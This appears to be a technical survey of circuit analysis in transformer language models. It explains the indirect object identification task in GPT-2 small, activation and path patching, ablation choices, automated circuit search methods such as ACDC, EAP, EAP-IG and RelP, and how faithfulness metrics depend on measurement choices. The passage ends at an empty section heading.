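# Circuit-level analysis of transformer language models: methods, findings and publication status

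## What is a circuit in a transformer language model?

A circuit is a small part of a language model's internal computation that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Circuit analysis looks for these parts and the connections between them. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a model computes its output. Developers choose how a model learns, but training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model does, and produces no explanation of them.

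Most circuit research on language concerns transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current systems. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that transformers are easier to analyze because they consist of repeated modules and combine the modules' results by addition.

### One prompt, from tokens to logits

A competent reader would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls this task indirect object identification (IOI), because the model has to name the person who receives the drink. The paper studies the task in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. The task suits analysis because a short procedure solves it: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice,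 and output the one that remains. Determining whether the model follows a similar procedure requires examining its internals.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. This prompt has fourteen tokens, counting the comma. For each token, the model looks up a vector (here a list of 768 numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each of the fourteen positions has its own residual stream, which starts as the sum of these two vectors.

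Every layer then adds to the stream twice, first from its attention heads and then from its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron):

stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

An attention head carries information from earlier positions to the current one. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. An MLP block works on one position at a time. In GPT-2 small, it multiplies the position's vector of 768 numbers by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers.

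After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, which belongs to the second "to", by the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

This architecture rules out some explanations of IOI. The residual stream at the final "to" initially contains no information about "Mary", and MLP blocks cannot move information between positions, so at least one attention head must move the name there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a model that has no layers, only the initial embedding lookup and the final unembedding. This model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

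### The logit difference

Researchers usually measure a model's performance on IOI by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives the correct name, "Mary", a logit of 15 and the wrong name, "John", a logit of 12. Softmax makes a token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit, so the difference of 3 makes "Mary" e³, or about 20, times as probable as "John". If the difference were zero, the two names would be equally probable, and if it were negative, "John" would be more probable.

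The logit difference is useful for studying changes inside the model. If a change adds 2 to both logits, the difference stays at 3, as it should, because the model has become more likely to produce a name but no better at choosing between the two. However, the measure ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so a model could have a large logit difference even if it gave "the" a higher logit than either name.

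Wang and colleagues generated IOI sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task and model, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The prompts may differ, and so may the success criterion. It is much easier for the right name to outscore one wrong name than to outscore every other token in the model's vocabulary of about 50,000.

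### Why the model can be drawn as a graph

Because each layer only adds to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the output of every head and MLP block. The unembedding is linear, so the logit difference splits up the same way. In the invented example, the 3 might consist of 0.2 from the starting vector, 2.6 from one late head, −0.7 from another head that favours John, and 0.9 from everything else. Layer normalisation complicates this split because it rescales the stream before each read by an amount that depends on the whole vector. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that step into the neighbouring weights and treat what is left as a common scaling factor.

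Measuring what each component adds directly to the output misses its indirect effects. A head in layer 3 might add nothing to the output directly and still matter a great deal, because a head in layer 9 uses what it added to the residual stream. The residual stream does no processing of its own, and whatever a component adds stays there unless a later one cancels it. So every component can in principle affect every later component.

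This gives the computation graph, in which each component is a node and each route by which one node's output can enter another's input is an edge. Edges run only from earlier computation to later. For GPT-2 small, the graph has 158 nodes: 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, the starting vectors and the final output. Each head has three separate inputs, described below, and counting a connection to each input as its own edge gives 32,491 edges. Splitting every node by token position makes the graph larger.

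A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, a set of nodes and edges that supposedly produces one behaviour. Wang and colleagues propose a circuit for IOI with 26 heads.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

The 2021 framework usefully separates an attention head's two jobs, choosing which positions to read from and determining what to write to the stream. For a head at the final "to", three small matrices convert each stream vector into a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The head multiplies the query at "to" entry by entry with the key at each position up to and including its own, then adds up the products to get one score per position. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, "Mary" might get 0.7, each "John" 0.1, and the other tokens might share the remaining 0.1. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights,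 and a fourth matrix expands the result to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream at "to".

The four matrices only ever act in pairs. If x_i is the stream vector at position i, then, leaving out a constant scaling factor:

- score of position j, seen from position i = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK combines the query and key matrices
- output at position i = the sum over j of (weight of j) × W_OV x_j, where W_OV combines the value matrix and the output matrix

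The query-key part of an attention head determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output-value part determines how those tokens affect its output. Elhage and colleagues call these parts the "QK circuit" and the "OV circuit", using "circuit" more narrowly than most later work does. To justify the split, they propose a thought experiment in which one runs a one-layer model without MLP blocks, records all its attention weights, then runs it again with those weights held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

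Because an attention head's query-key and output-value parts work separately, one-layer models make a particular kind of mistake. A single head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its query-key part can make both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", but its output-value part uses only "keep", so it promotes both "mind" and "bay" after either preposition. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the weights of their small models.

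They also found that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models appeared to be mainly copiers, meaning that when the head attends to a token, it raises that token's logit. They inferred this from a summary statistic of the weights that they call imperfect, though it agreed with their inspection by eye. A copying head can perform the last step of IOI if something directs it to "Mary" and away from "John".

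An earlier attention head's output can enter a later head through any of the three inputs counted above. Through the query or key, it changes where the later head attends, and through the value, it changes what the later head moves. Heads can only combine this way in a model with at least two attention layers. Elhage and colleagues found that their two-layer models used such combinations to continue repeated text, through what they named induction heads.

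### Neurons, features and superposition

Heads and MLP blocks are coarse units. A neuron is a finer one: it is one of the 3,072 intermediate numbers inside an MLP block. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why the term applies to these numbers and not to the 768 numbers of the residual stream. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neuron a meaningful unit. Nothing similar happens in the stream. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and the model would behave identically, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything.

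A feature is a direction or learned unit in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while running) that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as "a person's name" or "French text". A direction may be a single neuron or a combination of many. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) considers three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. It leans towards the third, which it acknowledges is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add that a feature should affect what the model does and not merely accompany the concept, a requirement that matters for circuits.

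Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes features harder to find. In the standard example, from *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They checked that it was not responding to some subtle resemblance between cats and cars. Polysemantic neurons make circuit diagrams hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections between concepts.

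Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. The hypothesis is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly so. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced superposition in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so the overlap seldom does harm. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons can have other causes.

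### From vision models to transformers

The idea of a circuit started with image models. *Zoom In* studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and proposed that its features connect through weights to form circuits that a person can read. One neuron in the middle of the network detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Others detect curves, and their weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer are arranged along a curve. In this work, the nodes of a circuit were neurons or directions, and the edges were the trained weights between adjacent layers.

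Transformers did not fit that picture well, since attention heads have no counterpart in InceptionV1 and the residual stream connects layers that are far apart. The 2021 framework introduced new tools but applied them only to models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, a restriction the paper calls a major weakness. Wang and colleagues then studied a small but complete language model. They used whole attention heads as nodes, which they acknowledge is coarser than the original definition. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) traces how the term widened in this way, until some authors applied it to almost any flow of information through a model. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) notes that the precise definition still varies from paper to paper.

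Circuits also differ in scope. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, which should account for a whole dataset of similar prompts, from circuits for a single query, which trace how features led to one particular output. An account of how GPT-2 small handled the sentence about Mary and John may be correct for that sentence but wrong when the names are changed.

### What a full explanation has to deliver

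*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) borrows its definition of a mechanism from the philosophers of science William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, for whom a mechanism performs its function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) turn much the same idea into a procedure with three steps, which are to split the network into parts, propose a role for each part and its interactions, and test the proposals. For IOI, a list of 26 heads would complete only the first step. The second step requires saying what each head does, such as "this head copies whichever name it attends to", and what determines where it attends.

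*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring a causal chain from input to output with no unexplained gaps. The IOI study does not meet it, since the researchers say they do not understand what the MLP blocks contribute. Even a complete and true explanation must also be short enough for a person to understand. For a one-layer model without MLP blocks, Elhage and colleagues could write out everything an attention head does as tables over pairs of tokens, but a single table has around 2.5 billion entries. They write that no algorithmic mystery remains, but that there is far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

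Most of the difficulty lies in the third demand, evidence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe that the field's attention is shifting from what researchers can see inside a model to how such observations support a claim about mechanism. A head may attend to "Mary" on every prompt while later components ignore what it writes, and watching the head would not reveal this. Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence for their curve detectors. For the most demanding kind, they set all the weights by hand according to their theory and obtained detectors that behaved much like the originals. They also said that any circuit should be tested by whether someone who understands it can predict what will change when the weights do.

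## How are circuits found by changing a model's internal activations?

To test whether an attention head matters, researchers change its output and measure the effect on the logits. In the basic technique, activation patching, they run the model on one prompt but replace one internal activation with its value from another prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. Path patching and most automated search methods are versions of this experiment that are more precise or take less compute.

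### Activation patching on one prompt

Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the clean prompt. For the corrupted prompt, change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so every activation in one has a counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out three runs, shown here with invented figures:

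1. Clean run: run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. The logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is 3.
2. Corrupted run: run the model on the corrupted prompt. The difference, still "Mary" minus "John", is now −3.
3. Patched run: run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with the output saved from the clean run. Later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream. The difference is now 0.

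Patching this head moved the logit difference by 3 out of a possible 6, so its effect is 0.5. In general:

normalised effect = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Repeating the third run for every head and averaging over many prompt pairs (Zhang and Nanda used 500) shows which heads matter.

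Researchers can also patch a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising, and call the version above denoising. Denoising tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The results can differ. Suppose heads A and B both feed head C. If C needs both of them, noising A alone breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted. If either one is enough for C, denoising A alone restores the behaviour, but noising A alone doesn't break it because B still works.

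Both arrangements occur in real models. GPT-2 small has backup heads that start copying the name when researchers disable the heads that normally do so, which makes the disabled heads look less important than they are. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. In denoising, a late component's activation saved from the clean run already reflects the clean activations of everything before it, so patching it in can restore the behaviour even though the earlier components also matter.

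### Path patching: one connection at a time

Activation patching shows that a head matters but not which later components use its output. Path patching changes only what one component, the receiver, gets from another, the sender. Wang and colleagues introduced it for their IOI study, with four forward passes (a forward pass is one ordinary run of the model):

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
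2. Do the same on the other prompt.
3. Run the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the other prompt and every other head held at its original output. Record the input that the receiver would get, for instance its query.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. The change in the logit difference is the effect of the connection.

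The third pass blocks every route through an intermediate head but recomputes the MLPs, so a "direct" connection in the IOI study may still pass through an MLP.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affected the logits, then for heads that affected the queries of those heads, and so on towards the input. This found more than patching whole heads did. Zhang and Nanda tried the latter with the name swap above and detected only one of the three main heads that copy the name. They concluded that a full account of the circuit needed both path patching and considerable manual inspection. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later turned path patching into a general formalism for stating and testing which paths produce a behaviour.

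### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

Patching in an activation from a corrupted prompt is one way to ablate a component (remove its contribution). Two other ways are common, and each tests something different.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero to show what the model does without that output. However, the component may never normally output zero, and later components may rely on its usual output as a constant offset. The model can then break even if the component carries no information about the task. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

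Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies between prompts, so the experiment tests whether the model depends on that information. The choice of reference set determines what is removed. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged each template separately, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

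Counterfactual ablation, which is the same as noising, replaces a component's activation with its value on one specific other prompt. It shows whether the model's output depends on the information the component carries about the difference between the two prompts. The model produces the replacement value on real text, but that value may never occur naturally alongside the remaining clean activations.

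An older way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping tokens. In GPT-2 XL, noise made the peak effect of the MLP blocks on factual recall two to five times as high as swapping did. On IOI, the two methods identified different sets of heads, and noise made one helpful head look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend swapping tokens.

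Researchers still use different types of ablation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use mean ablation for their main tests in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Li and Subramani (2026) use zero ablation in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and report that their conclusions also held under mean ablation. That check is worthwhile because the type of ablation can change which circuit a method recovers for the same model and task, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out.

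### How the corrupted prompt defines the task

Patching can only detect components that behave differently on the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds those that detect the language and may miss those that recall the landmark's location.

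The same holds for IOI. The table uses their examples, adapted to the clean prompt "Mary and John … John", where the right answer is "Mary", the first name in the sentence.

| Corrupted prompt | Right answer | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | John, the second name | Which name to output, and its place in the sentence |
| John and Mary … Mary | John, the first name | Which name to output, but not its place |
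| Mary and John … Sally | None | Whether a name occurs twice at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | Everything that depends on the names |

If a head signals only that some name has occurred twice, its output is the same on the clean prompt and the first two corrupted prompts. Patching it there has no effect, even if the model cannot do the task without it. Zhang and Nanda used the first corruption. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) used the third, and Wang and colleagues used the fourth. All three papers studied IOI in GPT-2 small, but their experiments could detect different things. None of the four corruptions would reveal a component that merely makes the model expect a name, because every prompt in the table calls for one.

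Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when exploring what each component tracks, and a wide range of changes when confirming a finished circuit. The choice of metric also affects which components researchers detect. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring the probability of the right answer instead of the logit difference can miss components that work against that answer.

Suitable prompt pairs are easy to generate from templates, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that they are much harder to write for natural text or for behaviour with several steps. Arora and colleagues do without a pair by comparing each activation with zero. This lets the method work on ordinary text but loses the control that a well-chosen second prompt provides.

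### ACDC: testing every edge

Finding a circuit by hand can take hundreds of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated them with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery):

1. Start with the whole computation graph and choose a threshold, τ.
2. Go through the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time and replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
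3. Measure how far the model's predictions now are from the original ones, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If corrupting the edge increased the divergence by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. The edges that remain form the circuit.

Each test takes a forward pass, so searching GPT-2 small takes about 32,000 passes over the data, and changing the threshold requires a new search. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on the Greater-Than task, in which the model must continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

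ACDC tests edges in sequence, so its result can depend on the order. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, the algorithm removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect the result in one experiment. ACDC also tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely, and its results depended heavily on the metric and the corrupted prompts.

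### Attribution patching and EAP: a straight-line estimate

Let L be the metric, such as the logit difference, and let e be the activation that an edge carries. The exact effect of patching the edge is

exact effect = L(clean prompt, with e set to e_corrupted) − L(clean prompt)

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, estimate that computing this takes two forward passes per edge per prompt, or about 65 million passes for GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts.

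Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces all these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e, with the gradient taken at the clean activation

The gradient ∂L/∂e gives the rate at which the metric changes with each number in e. Multiplying it by the actual change in e predicts the effect on the metric, assuming this rate stays constant throughout the change. A backward pass, also used in training, computes the gradients for every activation at once. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of changing each activation in the model.

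Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges, ranked them by absolute score and kept the top ones. This method, edge attribution patching (EAP), needs little compute because a component's input is the sum of what its incoming edges carry. The same gradient at that input can therefore be used to score all of those edges, and only the activation difference depends on the component each edge comes from.

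EAP's estimates were poor approximations of the exact effects. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found an R² of 0.27 between the two, meaning that one accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. EAP nevertheless recovered published circuits about as well as ACDC did. Syed and colleagues suggested using EAP to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on the rest. They overstated how quickly ACDC's computation grows when they wrote that it grows exponentially with the number of nodes. ACDC needs one test per edge, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

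### Saturation, and the fix in EAP-IG

The straight-line estimate can miss an effect completely. Suppose the metric depends on a single activation a and equals min(a, 1), so it rises with a up to 1 and then stays flat. The clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0.

- Exact patching: the metric falls from 1 to 0, an effect of size 1.
- Gradient at the clean point: the slope at a = 2 is 0, so the estimate is 2 × 0 = 0.
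- Integrating along the path: the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. The average slope is 0.5, so the estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

This problem is called saturation. The clean activation is so far into the flat region that a small change makes no difference, although removing it entirely would. A gradient taken at the corrupted point would overestimate the effect, giving 2.

Hanna and colleagues adapted the third calculation to make EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It keeps EAP's formula but averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. They chose five points, so the method takes about five times as much computation as EAP. In the example, the slopes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so five points would give 0.8. More points would give a result closer to 1.

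In a real model, EAP-IG remains an approximation no matter how many points it uses. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, so all the activations change together, whereas exact patching changes one activation and leaves the rest clean. A variant that blends the activations themselves is closer to the example, but it takes more compute in deeper models.

EAP-IG also allows researchers to use KL divergence as the metric, which EAP cannot. EAP computes its gradients before anything is changed, when the divergence from the original predictions is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient, and therefore every score, is zero.

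### Relevance patching and second-order corrections

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which avoids the repeated backward passes of EAP-IG (2024). Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining a network's output. During the backward pass, it treats parts of the computation as constants, including the attention weights and the number by which layer normalisation divides. The nonlinear function in many MLP blocks multiplies its input by a factor that depends on that input, and RelP holds this factor fixed too.

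The saturation example shows why this can help. At a = 2, the metric min(a, 1) equals 0.5 × a. Holding the factor of 0.5 fixed gives a slope of 0.5 and an estimated effect of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct if the corrupted activation is 0. If the corrupted activation were 1, the true effect would be 0. The ordinary gradient would correctly give 0, but the fixed factor would give 0.5.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. RelP improved most on attribution patching for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the most striking case, the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP takes as much computation as attribution patching. Arora and colleagues used RelP to score individual neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which took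 one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

Another approach keeps the gradient and estimates its error. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) add a second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, to the linear approximation. Here δ is the change in the activation, and H contains the second derivatives of the metric, which describe how the gradient changes. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, and little from the patched component's own nonlinearity. When they corrected the estimates for MLP neurons using only each neuron's own curvature, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction.

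Their correction takes one extra backward pass per component, and they can repeat it in steps along the path. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22% | 47% | 18% |
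| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53% | 50% | 49% |

The correction works well on IOI in two of the three models but does little for factual recall. In Pythia-410M, an open research model, a single correction step made the estimates worse because the activations changed too much for one curve to fit. A single step would not help with saturation either, because the metric is flat at a = 2 and its first and second derivatives are both zero. Still, the corrections are practical in models where more exact methods are not. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrating the gradient separately for every head in an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. The one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours.

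### Learned masks

The gradient methods score each edge as if nothing else in the model had changed. Researchers can instead train a mask that selects the whole circuit at once. Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method of this kind, Subnetwork Probing, by giving each component a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its clean and corrupted activations. Training adjusts these numbers, but not the model's weights, to keep the predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty favours masks that keep few components. After training, they round each number to 0 or 1.

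Edge Pruning (2024) and DiscoGP (2025) also search for circuits by training masks. The more recent IBCircuit needs no corrupted prompts. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that includes IBCircuit and by default trains it for 1,000 passes through the data. This is far more than EAP needs, but the number of passes does not depend on the number of edges.

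A trained mask can account for components that back each other up, which methods that score edges separately tend to miss. But training may assemble a subnetwork that imitates the behaviour without being the part of the model that produces it. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by running their methods on networks whose trained weights they had reset. Subnetwork Probing still fit the target to some extent, and they concluded that it was somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist.

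### What researchers use now

The table gives the approximate cost of scoring every edge in GPT-2 small for one pair of prompts.

| Method | Year | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | – | About 32,500 forward |
| ACDC | 2023 | About 32,500 forward for each threshold |
| EAP | 2023 | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG, five points | 2024 | About five times EAP |
| RelP | 2025 | 2 forward, 1 backward |
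| Learned masks | 2021 onwards | 1 forward and 1 backward per training step, often for hundreds of steps or more |

Gradient methods have largely replaced ACDC for searching large models, and EAP-IG and RelP have largely replaced plain EAP. Seth and colleagues offer thirteen search methods in their library and recommend EAP-IG as the default. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP scores for the same example agreed only weakly. Researchers still use exact patching as the standard for judging gradient-based estimates, but they generally run it only on a short list of components picked out by a method that needs less compute.

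To turn a list of edge scores into a circuit, researchers must choose how many edges to keep. Hanna and colleagues tried sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 when the smaller circuits failed. They wanted a circuit with 1–2% of the model's edges that preserved at least 85% of its performance. A greedy search, which builds the circuit step by step, worked better than taking the highest-scoring edges. They then deleted any node left without an incoming or outgoing edge, since it could no longer carry information from the prompt to the output.

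## How is a proposed circuit tested, and which search methods score best?

The basic test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's behaviour survives. That share is the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the chosen measure, usually the average logit difference over a set of prompts, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, and 2.5 for the circuit alone. The circuit recovers 2.0 of the 2.5 that full ablation removes, so its faithfulness is 0.8. Wang and colleagues did not subtract the fully ablated score in their IOI study, so their method would give 2.5 / 3.0, or about 0.83.

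Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Suppose one head favours "John" and lowers the full model's logit difference by 0.7. A circuit that includes everything except this head would have a difference of about 3.7 and a faithfulness of (3.7 − 0.5) / 2.5 = 1.28. This circuit would do the task better than the full model, which makes it a less accurate description of the model. Real scores can be much further from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M, a very small research model, on one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence. Two circuits in Google's larger Gemma model scored only 0.07 and 0.23.

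### Necessity, sufficiency and size

A faithfulness near 1 is evidence that a circuit is sufficient, meaning it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model. The circuit may still not be necessary, because other components might also produce the behaviour. Completeness tests this by ablating the circuit, keeping everything else, and applying the same formula. Under Arora and colleagues' definitions, a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If the rest of the model still had a logit difference of 1.0 in the example above, completeness would be (1.0 − 0.5) / 2.5 = 0.2. Wang and colleagues used a more demanding version, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike.

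The whole model passes both tests perfectly, so passing them means little unless the circuit's size is limited. Minimality requires that a circuit have no parts that could be removed without affecting the behaviour.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
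- Independence: after ablation of the circuit, the model's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to its original score on that prompt.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. Two came from models that the program Tracr had compiled from code, so the circuits were known in advance, and both passed all three tests. Two others came from very small transformers. The one for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three tests. The researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

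The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four circuits found in trained models also did more damage than ablating an equally large random set of edges outside it. However, when Shi and colleagues ablated using activations from a corrupted prompt, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because a circuit passes whenever the data do not show a clear difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real one.

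### How the score changes with the ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), 2024) examines how much a faithfulness score depends on how researchers measure it. It compares the procedures of seven earlier studies and finds that no two are the same.

Their main case was the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, using mean ablation of whole heads at specific token positions. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and varied the procedure:

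- Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score. With separate treatment of each token position, the median was well over 100%, although this version best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed.
- Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score.
- Averaging over a larger reference set raised the score.
- The circuit scored higher on sentences in which the repeated name came first than on those in which it came second.

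Some combinations gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues argue that such results would have made the original researchers less confident in their circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. If the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit has 2 on both, averaging the differences first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Scores on single IOI prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still behave quite differently from the model on many prompts.

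The choice of ablation can even change which circuit counts as correct. One of the compiled models, which calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x, has an edge that carries information about token positions. These positions are the same on every prompt, so the edge seems unnecessary when its activation is replaced with one from another prompt, but essential when its activation is set to zero. Conmy and colleagues had searched for circuits by swapping in activations from other prompts, then compared the results with a reference circuit defined by setting activations to zero. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three search methods they tried recovered the reference circuit perfectly. They concluded that researchers must specify an ablation and a metric, as well as a set of prompts, to define a best circuit.

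### MIB: one procedure for every method

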